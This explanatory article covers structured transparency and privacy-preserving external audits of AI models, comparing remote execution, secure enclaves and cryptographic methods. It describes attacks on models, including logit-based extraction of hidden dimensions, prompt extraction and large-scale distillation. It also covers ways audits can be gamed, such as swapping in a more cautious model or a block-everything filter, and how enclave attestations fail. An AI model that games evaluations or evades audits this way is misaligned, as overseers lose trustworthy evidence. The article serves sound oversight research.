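# Structured transparency and privacy-preserving oversight of AI

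## What structured transparency is and the problems it addresses

Structured transparency means controlling who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it, so that information can be used only for agreed purposes. The practice is ancient, though the name is recent. A secret ballot lets the public learn the count without learning how anyone voted. A bomb-sniffing dog lets a guard clear a suitcase without seeing its contents. Researchers are now trying to get the same effect with cryptography and special hardware, partly to inspect AI models that companies keep secret.

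### The evaluator's dilemma

A company that trains a large AI model usually keeps the weights, the numbers that training produces, to itself. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Outsiders use the model by sending it prompts, the texts it responds to. They often measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator, the outside party that tests or audits the model, can learn a good deal this way but often needs more information.

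*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what the evaluator and the model owner each need and what each keeps private. The evaluator may need to know exactly which version is under test, and may need a version without safeguards to find the upper limit of what the model can do. It may also want the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and in some cases the weights or the training data. The model owner, meaning the company or state that holds the model, has reasons to refuse nearly all of this. The most advanced commercial models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and competitors could benefit from details of a model's design. People could also use a description of a model's safeguards to get round them, and the training data may contain users' private material.

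The evaluator also has secrets. If the owner can record the test questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and the test would then measure memory instead of ability. This risk was one reason the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, held back their fully private questions and allowed OpenAI's o3 model to be tested only on a "semi-private" set. If a test concerns cyberattacks or weapons, the questions themselves may also be dangerous.

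Bucknall and his co-authors describe the conflict in set notation. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information the model owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> the information it requires from the evaluator. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> be the information the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information it requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if either *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> or *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> is non-empty, and a mutual privacy problem if both are. The second overlap can arise when an evaluator wants to keep its code private, since the owner may reasonably want to read that code before it runs on the owner's most valuable asset.

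Companies have mostly responded to the problem by refusing access or granting it slowly. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that they cite user privacy, system security and the value of their intellectual property. The outside studies that do go ahead typically require long legal agreements, a visit to a secure room or tight limits on the questions, none of which suits routine inspection. The dilemma also arises in checks much smaller than a full audit. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers outputs that only outside judgement, such as a physician's, can check, and warns that the checking can itself expose sensitive data.

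### Where the framework comes from

The technology theorist Eric Drexler proposed the name "structured transparency". Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel, Claudia Ghezzou Cuervas-Mons and Allan Dafoe published the framework in December 2020, in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. It followed more than two years of discussion in and around the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then in Oxford, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Under the paper's definition, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it meets standards, set beforehand, for who should know what, when they should know it, and how they may use it. Whether a system is structurally transparent therefore depends on the standards for a particular use.

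The 2020 paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Its three worked examples concern shared research data, household energy meters and credit scores. In 2023, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, applied the framework to AI oversight. It examined how the framework could support outside scrutiny of advanced models, proof that a deployed model is the audited one, and joint control of a model by several parties. A revision of the 2020 paper in March 2024, *Structured transparency*, added Drexler as an author and recast the subject as a problem of collaboration in general. In the revision, the term means the ability to lower the risks and costs of working together by defining and enforcing precise flows of information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the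 leading AI companies, cites the framework.

### Four problems with sharing information

Trask and colleagues trace most disputes over sensitive information to what they call the copy problem. Once someone shares information, they have no technical means of controlling what the recipient does with it. A hospital that sends patient records to a research group cannot take them back or stop the group from using them for another purpose. An AI developer faces the same problem when it releases a model's weights. As Bluemke and colleagues point out, the developer cannot verify how people use the model and has no technical way to stop a dangerous use. A licence may allow the developer to sue, but only if it discovers the breach.

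People lose control of information once they disclose it. The 2020 version of "Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" says this problem can "never truly be solved", and arguably should not be, while the introduction to the 2024 revision says only that no solution exists at present. Either way, the remaining option is to disclose less. This also limits what the framework can promise, because the result of an audit is information too. An evaluator who has learned that a model can break into a certain kind of network cannot be made to forget it.

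The difficulty grows with the number of parties. According to *Structured transparency*, a collaboration of *n* parties involves *n*(*n* − 1) trust relationships, because each party has to trust every other with what it shares. An owner and an evaluator have two such relationships, adding a regulator makes six, and ten parties have ninety.

Three further problems make the copy problem worse, though the paper argues that they can often be solved. One is bundling, the difficulty of sharing one fact without sharing others. A barman who needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to drink also sees the name, address and height on the customer's licence. The customer cannot simply cut out the date of birth and show that, because the surrounding details make it credible. Similarly, if an evaluator can measure a model's error rate on a thousand medical questions only by receiving the weights,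 the evaluator also gets all the model's other abilities and the means to run it indefinitely.

The edit problem is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Bluemke and her co-authors named it in 2023, and it is absent from the 2020 paper. A landlord who asks for a copy of a payslip runs this risk, as does the buyer of an audited AI model, who cannot tell whether the supplier changed it after the audit. Bucknall and his co-authors note that the version of a model that does best in an evaluation may not be the one that sells best, which gives owners a motive to present one version to the evaluator and another to the public.

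The traditional answer to these problems is a trusted third party who sees everything and reports only what matters. This creates the recursive oversight problem (the 2024 revision calls it recursive enforcement). The overseer now knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so somebody has to oversee the overseer. A tax inspector, for example, has to read a firm's accounts in detail to check them for fraud. An AI auditor that held the weights of several competing models, along with the secret test questions for all of them, would be an attractive target for thieves, and each company would have to trust it not to favour a rival.

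### Five components

An information flow is the path information takes from its holders, through any computation, to those who receive the result. Trask and his co-authors divide control of such a flow into five parts and illustrate them with a letter sent by post. The last column of the table extends the comparison to a model audit.

| Component | Definition | In a letter | In a model audit |
|---|---|---|---|
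| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it. | The envelope: the postal service carries a text it cannot read. | The evaluator tests weights it cannot see, with questions the owner cannot see. |
| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work back from it to hidden inputs. | The writer keeps sensitive matters out of the text. | The evaluator cannot rebuild weights or training records from the answers. |
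| Input verification | The recipient can check that what went into a computation came from the stated source and that nobody altered it. | The signature. | The evaluator can check that the weights under test belong to the version on sale. |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the agreed computation ran correctly. | The wax seal, which shows that nobody tampered with the letter. | Both sides can check that the score came from the agreed test code. |
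| Flow governance | Each party with a stake in the information has a guarantee that its use will stay as agreed, through control over who may approve, change or stop the flow. | A safe with a combination lock that only the recipient can open. | No test runs until owner and evaluator have both approved it. |

The two kinds of privacy protect against different people. An envelope stops those who handle a letter in transit from reading it, but it doesn't limit what the recipient learns. If the writer mentions an illness as an excuse, the recipient will know about the illness.

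The analogy works less well for verification. Carrying a letter involves hardly any computation, so a seal that proves nobody changed the text does much the same job as a signature that proves who wrote it. The paper acknowledges that the difference between input and output verification can be slight or absent in such cases. The difference is clearer when the input goes through substantial computation. A model's owner could run the wrong test on the right model, or the right test on the wrong model, and each takes a separate check to catch.

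Open University's *Structured Transparency*, a teaching text, describes a safe with one lock for every party that has a stake, so that it opens only when all of them bring their keys. This is a better picture of flow governance than a safe with one combination, which leaves a single person in charge, and it is closer to what an audit needs. Cryptography is only one way to enforce this kind of control. In *Security without Dystopia*, a July 2024 essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler lists familiar administrative controls, including a cap on how many questions an investigator may ask (a query budget), filters on the kind of question, time windows for access, and permissions that overseers can revoke. He was thinking mainly of state surveillance and arms control, but an AI company could apply all of these to an evaluator's account.

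Not every information flow needs all five components. Output privacy is pointless when the person who supplies the data also receives the result, since they already know the input. In their energy-meter example, Trask and his co-authors drop both kinds of verification, reasoning that no party gains by corrupting the readings. An AI audit needs all five, because each side has something to hide, the owner has a motive to make its system look safer than it is, and the evaluator wants to learn something new. The 2020 paper calls flows with that last feature aggregation flows and ranks them as the hardest of its three types, above carrying a message and processing someone's data for them.

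### What goes wrong when a component is missing

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a model could help someone plan a cyberattack. The owner loads the weights into a sealed computer that the evaluator cannot open, which gives the weights input privacy, and the evaluator sends in questions. The evaluator also asks for the probabilities behind each answer, because they reduce the number of repeat runs needed for a reliable result and are required to calculate some standard scores. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that outsiders can use these probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture. The results can therefore reveal secrets about the model even if nobody opens the computer.

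Now suppose the owner and the evaluator fix that leak. The sealed computer releases a single number, the share of dangerous requests that the model refused, and neither side learns anything else. But before the test, the owner loads a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells. The number accurately describes a model that no customer will use. Here the privacy protections have done harm, because an evaluator who could see into the machine might have noticed the switch. This is why Trask and his co-authors say that privacy and verification are in tension. Bluemke and her co-authors match each of the two missing checks to one of the two kinds of verification. The owner should be able to prove which version the evaluator tested and that it ran the evaluator's code unaltered.

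In the world of paper there is often no way out of that tension, since the usual way to verify something is to look at it. The case for optimism in the 2020 paper rests on privacy-enhancing technologies, technical tools that let people use or check information without full disclosure of it. Five of them matter most for AI audits:

- A commitment is a short published value that fixes a hidden object, such as a set of weights, so that nobody can later swap it.
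- A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.
- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.
- Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one record in the data.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth.

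Enclaves and multi-party computation mainly serve input privacy, differential privacy serves output privacy, and commitments and zero-knowledge proofs serve verification. Multi-party computation can also serve flow governance, because the parties can set it up so that nothing runs without their participation. According to the 2020 paper, an auditor could use such tools to confirm that a test ran properly while learning only its result. That would make the recursive oversight problem much less serious, since the overseer would no longer hold the secrets. In 2020 this was largely a forecast. General-purpose software for it did not yet exist, as the paper acknowledged, and OpenMined has run its trial audits since then.

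According to the Open University text, the practical lesson of separating the five properties is that people should decide which property they need before choosing a tool. They tend to start with the tool ("we need an enclave"), although an enclave may be only one of several ways to get that property.

### Appropriate flows, and who decides what is appropriate

The framework takes its idea of privacy from the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum. Her theory of contextual integrity holds that people care more about whether information flows appropriately than about restricting it, and that what is appropriate depends on the setting. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about a symptom. The patient has lost no privacy, but it would be a violation if an insurer or employer had the same information. Nissenbaum describes the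 norms of a setting with five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Older theories defined privacy as control over information or as limits on access to it, and contextual integrity includes both in a broader social account.

*Syft 0.5* (2021), a paper on OpenMined's software, describes structured transparency as an extension of this theory. Nissenbaum's parameters help us judge whether a flow is proper, and the five components describe what is needed to hold a flow to that standard when it passes through computers. Trask and his co-authors therefore separate the question of which flow we want (the end) from the question of how to enforce it without leaks (the means). In an election, the end is for everyone to know the count and nobody to know a neighbour's vote, and the ballot box is a means.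 Their paper deals only with means, because communities with different values will give different answers about ends.

That is a sensible way to limit a paper, but it leaves out a lot. The paper itself includes the example of a company that trains an algorithm on people's online activity with flawless encryption and differential privacy, then uses what it learns to manipulate them. Every technical guarantee holds and the people are no better off, which is why the paper's advice is always to ask "ideal for whom?" The gap is wider for AI than for medicine, where doctors and patients have had a very long time to settle what a doctor may repeat. No comparable custom exists for who may examine a model's weights or what an evaluator may tell the public afterwards, so the parties to an audit have to negotiate these rules before any tool can enforce them.

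### Publication, confidentiality agreements and structured access

Publication is the simplest form of transparency. An owner that publishes a model's weights lets everyone test the model, but permanently gives up control over its use, including harmful uses. Structured transparency aims to give an evaluator the answers it needs to particular questions while the weights stay where they are.

Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the evaluator receives the secret and promises not to misuse it. The agreement relies on the threat of a lawsuit, so it deters only people who fear being sued, and it can be enforced only after someone notices a breach. A technical barrier prevents the breach by never giving the evaluator anything it could leak. The two can be used together, and Trask and his co-authors expect legal and social measures to provide part of the protection, especially against the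 copy problem, which no tool removes.

Structured access is closely related to structured transparency, and people often confuse the two. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, introduced the term in *Structured access* (2022) for an arrangement in which developers let others use an AI system without handing it over. The developer restricts what users can do with the system and prevents them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get round the restrictions. The standard example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own computers and opened to others through an API, a channel for sending in prompts and getting back answers. OpenAI banned certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could watch for violations and cut off offenders. Shevlane argues in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that the great advantage of this arrangement is that the developer can reverse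 its decision to share. The harms of a technology often become clear only after it has spread widely, and by then a developer can still shut down an API but cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

An API of this sort partly achieves structured transparency. Bluemke and her co-authors credit it with solving the copy and bundling problems for the owner, who shares answers but keeps the weights. It does little for the evaluator. Because the owner runs the machine, it can read and store every test question, and the evaluator has to take the owner's word for which model produced the answers. The owner also sets the rules. Shevlane observed that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and suggested that a neutral third party might do it instead. Structured access governs what outsiders can do with a system and usually protects only the owner, whereas structured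 transparency governs what each side can learn about the other and requires proof as well as privacy.

The two overlap. Shevlane also proposed that researchers could send in code to run on a model's internals and get back only the results, and he named OpenMined as a group working on the necessary software. By 2026 some writers no longer distinguished between the two. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), for example, credits the research agenda on structured access with developing verification systems built on secure enclaves.

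## Running a test when neither side may see the other's secrets

Some companies that offer a model through an API promise "zero data retention", meaning they will not store what a customer sends. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it is unclear whether such promises cover outside evaluators, or whether anyone could check that a company keeps them. Input privacy would replace the promise with a technical barrier. Mutual privacy requires such barriers to protect both sides, but Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for secure audits protect only the model's owner.

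### What each side wants to hide

Besides the weights and the safeguards, the owner wants to protect the architecture (the number, size and kind of the model's layers), the training methods, and any techniques that improve answers by using more computing power on them. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Privacy law can also forbid the owner from sharing its users' data. An owner may also have less sympathetic motives, such as keeping its training data secret to make copyright claims harder to bring.

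The evaluator mainly wants to hide its test questions. A benchmark is useful because a model's score on a sample of questions predicts how it will do on similar questions it has never seen. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions, and 20 representative questions leak into its training data. It could already solve 12 of those, so memorising all 20 answers raises its score to 68 without making it better at anything else. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell that the extra eight points came from memorisation.

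Evaluators may also need to hide their methods. If an owner learns that the evaluator will judge a safety filter only by the share of dangerous requests it catches, the owner can submit a useless filter that scores 100% by blocking everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI company would hardly need software to detect a test, since it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout.

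There are two arguments for letting the owner watch the test. The first is that the owner could help the evaluators. After the evaluation group ARC (now METR) tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the group find more worrying behaviour if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an evaluator with deeper access would need less help, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort. The second argument is harder to dismiss. The owner needs to know that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, particularly when they have a model without safeguards, and the simplest way to find out is to read what they send to the model.

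### Remote execution

In remote execution, the evaluator's code travels to the model and only the result comes back. The US government has long handled sensitive statistics in a similar way. As OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains, researchers go to a secure building, analyse the data there, submit their code and leave without their results. Staff then review the code, run it and send the results on. OpenMined's software, PySyft, removes the need to travel:

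1. The owner copies the AI system, or records of its use, to a server, and adds mock versions that contain fake data.
2. The evaluator downloads the mock versions and uses them to write the audit code.
3. The evaluator submits the code to the owner.
4. The owner reads the code and approves or refuses it. A preset policy can also make this decision automatically, an option that *Syft 0.5* describes.
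5. The server runs the approved code on the real system, and the evaluator downloads the answer and nothing else.

This method lets evaluators propose any computation, while an ordinary API limits them to the kinds of question its designers foresaw. It also works for a model of any size with little loss of speed, because the code runs on unencrypted data.

In remote execution, the owner reads the code and controls the machine, so the owner can see any test questions that the code contains or loads while running. For this reason, Bucknall and colleagues judge that the method neglects the evaluator's privacy. The evaluator also has to trust the owner to run the code on the real system. Remote execution therefore suits audits whose methods don't need to be secret, such as checking whether a system treated two groups of users differently. OpenMined's worked example is an audit of a log of users'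 interactions with an AI system.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave lets both sides put their secrets into a machine that neither can open. The processor hides the secrets, even from the operating system, by isolating or encrypting part of its memory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how outsiders can know what software is running inside. As each piece of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It then signs the fingerprints with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

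A design for running AI models this way appears in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025); Pattern Labs is an AI security company. They had customers in mind, but an evaluator could take the customer's place:

1. The owner and the evaluator both read the source code of the program that will run in the enclave. The program loads and runs models in general and contains no secrets, so the owner can show it to anyone. Both sides check that it does not copy weights or questions anywhere else.
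2. Each side turns the source code into a finished program and confirms that the two results are identical. This reproducible build prevents whoever prepares the program from slipping in something extra.
3. The enclave starts and creates a public key, with which anyone can lock a message that only this enclave can unlock. The chip signs an attestation that contains the program's fingerprint and the public key.
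4. The owner's key server checks the attestation. If the fingerprint is the expected one, the server uses the enclave's public key to lock the key to the encrypted weights, and sends it. The evaluator makes the same check before sending its encrypted questions.
5. The enclave unlocks both, runs the model and releases the agreed result.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the owner keeps the key to the weights in its ordinary cloud account, a thief who takes over that account can rewrite the access rules and unlock the weights. The owner can avoid this by running the key server inside the enclave, but that setup is harder to build.

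Large models complicate this because they run on GPUs, chips that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once and have their own memory outside the processor's enclave. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can form its own protected area, with separate attestation, and exchange encrypted data with the processor. Even then, what stays secret depends on the program being run. Bucknall and colleagues note that in one early trial, the evaluator could still see the model's architecture.

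### Encrypted and split computation

Cryptography can hide inputs without special chips. Homomorphic encryption scrambles numbers so that a computer can add and multiply them without unscrambling them. The evaluator encrypts a question with a key that it never shares. The owner's server runs the model on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer, which only the evaluator can read. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The weights are stored unencrypted, but they never have to leave the owner's server.

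Running the test on encrypted data takes a great deal of extra computation. The encryption scheme that Fan and colleagues use cannot directly compute exponentials, divisions or square roots, all of which a language model needs. They approximate these operations with polynomials, which require only addition and multiplication and are accurate over the range of numbers they expect. Each encrypted number can also go through only a limited chain of multiplications before the server has to refresh it, which is slow.

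The system is not fully suited to auditing a secret model. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public, so they don't try to show that the answers keep the weights hidden. Their system also has the user's computer convert words into the model's internal numbers before encrypting them. If the model were secret, its owner would have to give the evaluator the conversion table, which is part of the weights. The owner must also accept that it cannot see what the evaluator is asking, and the evaluator must accept that the server might not follow the procedure.

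Secure multi-party computation usually works by splitting each secret into random-looking shares. Suppose the evaluator's question contains the number 12 and the owner's model contains the weight 6. Two servers, A and B, do the work, and all sums wrap round at 100, so that 112 becomes 12. The evaluator picks 65 at random for A and gives B 47, because 65 + 47 = 112. The owner gives A 20 and B 86, which make 106, or 6. Either share on its own is compatible with every number from 0 to 99, so neither server learns anything. To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares:

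- Server A: 65 + 20 = 85
- Server B: 47 + 86 = 133, or 33
- Combined: 85 + 33 = 118, or 18, which is 12 + 6

Multiplication is harder, because part of the calculation needs shares from both servers. The standard solution, by the cryptographer Donald Beaver, is to give the servers shares of two random numbers and their product in advance. Say these are 5, 8 and 40, which neither server knows. The servers then reveal only the differences 12 − 5 = 7 and 6 − 8 = −2, which say nothing about 12 and 6 to anyone who doesn't know the random numbers. The product they want is

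12 × 6 = (5 + 7) × (8 − 2) = 40 + (7 × 8) − (2 × 5) − (7 × 2) = 72.

The servers hold 40, 8 and 5 as shares and know 7 and −2 openly. Each server can therefore compute its share of the answer by adding its own shares and multiplying them by known numbers.

The random numbers work only once, so every calculation needs a fresh supply. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a two-server system for language models that also needs one-time material, and it counts the resources used to prepare that material separately from those used in the run. The servers also have to exchange messages throughout the calculation, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for each word. If outside companies run the servers, both sides must trust them not to pool their shares. The owner and the evaluator can avoid relying on outsiders by running one server each, since pooling would then expose their own secrets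 too.

### Speed, model size and trust

In November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported speeds for running the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 under homomorphic encryption. The model took 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Two months earlier, Fan and colleagues had needed 366.4 seconds on one H100 with a different method. At the newer speeds, a benchmark of 1,000 questions of that length would still take 26 hours on one GPU, or seven hours on eight, just to read the questions. Writing the answers takes further passes through the model, and many current models reason at length before they answer. *Cachemir* (2026) covers generating text under encryption, also on models of up to 8 billion weights.

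Fan and colleagues mention an earlier system, PUMA, that uses multi-party computation to run a model of similar size, with 7 billion weights. Multi-party computation gets slower as parties are added. In tests for *Federated Inference* (2026), a small neural network took about 72 milliseconds with two parties and 268 with five, not counting network delay. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of both cryptographic methods at 100 to 10,000 times.

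Enclaves are much faster if they include a GPU. *SpliTEE* (2026) tested models with 3 and 4 billion weights, which ran 14 times slower in a CPU's enclave than on an unprotected GPU. They were already 13 times slower on a CPU with no protection, so nearly all the slowdown came from giving up the GPU.

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) wrote in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Commercial use has since shown that they can. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala, a company that serves models only from enclaves, received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through one reseller in the month to 11 November 2026.

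| Method | What it hides | Whom the parties must trust | Speed | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | The model and data, but not the questions | The evaluator trusts the owner to run the code honestly | Normal, plus time for review | Any |
| Secure enclave | Both sides' secrets | Both trust the chip maker and whoever checked the program | Fast enough for commercial services on GPUs; 14 times slower on processors alone | The most advanced commercial models, in early tests |
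| Homomorphic encryption | The questions; the weights stay with the owner | The evaluator trusts the owner to follow the procedure | 25 to 95 seconds to read a short prompt | About 8 billion weights |
| Multi-party computation | Both sides' secrets | Both trust the servers to follow the procedure and not pool shares | Roughly 100 to 10,000 times slower | About 7 billion weights |

An enclave is currently the only practical way to test a leading commercial model on secret questions. The cryptographic methods are worth considering for small models, or for one small but very sensitive step of a larger audit.

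### Confidential inference at AI companies

Companies have built enclaves into AI services mainly because customers want privacy. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run such services, according to Gloria Z. Lugani and Narjala (2026), who work on the technology at Google Cloud, wrote in June that Google was extending it worldwide for running models and for fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular use).

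OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing a feature called Private Inference. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the feature lets customers use OpenAI's most powerful models without the company being able to read their prompts or answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”*, adds that the product is still in alpha, the first stage of testing, and has no price yet. It also describes a plan Anthropic announced in September, under which business customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts and encrypt it with their own keys. That plan protects stored records, rather than prompts while the model is processing them.

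These products could give evaluators the protection they lack when they use an ordinary API. Gloria Z points out that an auditor can check an attestation much as a customer's app does. The products may also help the owner supervise the test. In a related OpenAI service, automated checks look for misuse, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more, according to OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention*. An owner could use the same arrangement to learn, without reading the test questions, that an evaluator had exceeded the agreed limits.

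### Weaknesses of enclaves and the replies to them

Enclaves move trust to the chip maker. Anyone who holds a manufacturer's signing key, or can issue one, could produce a valid attestation for a machine that is not running the stated program. *Security Model*, which describes the AI company Cohere's enclave service, says customers need not trust Cohere or the cloud provider, but acknowledges that some of the hardware maker's low-level software is closed to inspection. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* shows that even the outside service that checks the attestations is Intel's. The parties could spread the risk by requiring keys from several vendors. Engineers have also published open designs for security chips, and some are used in commercial products, but outsiders still cannot easily confirm that a factory followed the design.

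Physical access is another weakness. Chip designers mainly wanted to stop software attacks, and someone who can physically tamper with the machine may be able to extract its keys. Gloria Z considers cameras and locked cages a reasonable deterrent in an ordinary data centre, but not against a government that controls the building. If one side of an audit hosts the machine, it has this advantage over the other, which is a reason to use a neutral data centre.

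Attackers can also learn secrets from side channels, which are indirect signs of what a chip is doing, such as its timing or pattern of memory use. Manufacturers can patch many of these leaks, though some patches slow the chip. An attestation therefore has to show which version of the chip's internal software is running, and the evaluator has to reject versions with known flaws.

The code inside the enclave can be flawed even when the chip works properly. An attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe, and it may miss settings that change what the program does. Miller describes two breaches that came to light in November 2026. At Phala, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, attackers exploited a flaw in open-source software that the enclave was running as intended.

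The main defence against hidden changes is a public log. The provider publishes the fingerprint of every version of its code and keeps the attestations, so that anyone can check later what ran on a given day. This would make it hard to secretly give one customer or evaluator a doctored version. But the log helps only if competent people examine the code behind the fingerprints. Miller found just one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that these smaller providers share. Volunteers had flagged part of NEAR AI's weakness as early as August but missed the steps that the attackers used. An evaluator with valuable questions would therefore need to commission its own expert review of the code before submitting those questions.

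## What an audit's answers reveal about the model

Even a flawless enclave releases the answers. The model computes them from its weights, so the evaluator who receives them learns something about the model. The answers can expose facts about the model's design, abilities that a rival can copy, and material from the training data.

### Design facts

To choose its next word, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. In early 2024, some commercial APIs revealed enough about these scores for outsiders to measure a part of the model that its owner kept secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* and tried it on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

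Just before it produces the scores, the model holds its working state as a list of *h* numbers. This *h* is the hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights **W**, which has one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. If *g*(*p*) is the list for a prompt *p*, the scores are

*z* = **W** · *g*(*p*).

The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. In Meta's early LLaMA models, *h* was between 4,096 and 8,192 and *l* was 32,000.

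All *l* scores come from only *h* numbers, so they cannot vary freely. If *h* is 2 and *l* is 3, the scores for each prompt are a point in three-dimensional space, but all these points lie on one plane. Anyone who plots a few of them can see the plane and conclude that *h* is 2. For a real model, the attacker sends random prompts and counts how many of the resulting score lists are independent, meaning that no combination of the others produces them. The count rises with each prompt until it reaches *h*, then stops. Rounding errors make this count inexact, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how far the lists spread in each independent direction. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

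No commercial API returned every score. OpenAI's showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bias to lift four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a reference token, and so rebuilt the full list of scores. They found that two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, at a cost of $1 and $2. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the team not to publish those for GPT-3.5. For under $20, the team also recovered all of **W** for ada and babbage, up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation. They saw no obvious way to reach any deeper layer.

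OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. The team also had an attack that looked only at which token the model chose, so hiding the probabilities would not have been enough. This attack adjusted the biases until the model chose an unlikely token, which reveals the gap between the scores. It needed about 15 times as many queries.

Providers have since closed other channels too. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many now restrict probabilities, and that OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Anthropic has also stopped letting users write the start of an answer for its newer models to continue. But the restrictions are uneven. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on the cost of copying models, still lists the log-probabilities of the top few tokens among the data that commercial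 APIs return.

An evaluator who asks for probabilities is therefore often asking for access that the owner has withdrawn from the public. The owner might agree, since the width is only a clue to a model's total size and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in their own attack. The owner could instead keep the probabilities inside the enclave, calculate the test result there and release only that result.

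Extracting a hidden prompt requires no mathematics. Many owners place private instructions before the user's text. The model reads these instructions as ordinary text, so it can repeat or paraphrase them in an answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving which model produced an answer, lists other facts that typical APIs already reveal, including the number of hidden reasoning tokens and the timing of the words as they arrive.

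### Copying a model through its answers

An outsider can reproduce much of what a model does without learning any of its weights. In distillation, someone sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The student learns more if the answers come with probabilities, which show the alternatives that were nearly as likely, or with written reasoning, which shows how the teacher broke the problem down.

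Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some of these exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide another model's training. Even outputs as short as a grade can therefore be worth collecting.

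That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024 and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. It is less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic's figures count exchanges, not any gain in the rivals' models, and Anthropic used them to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

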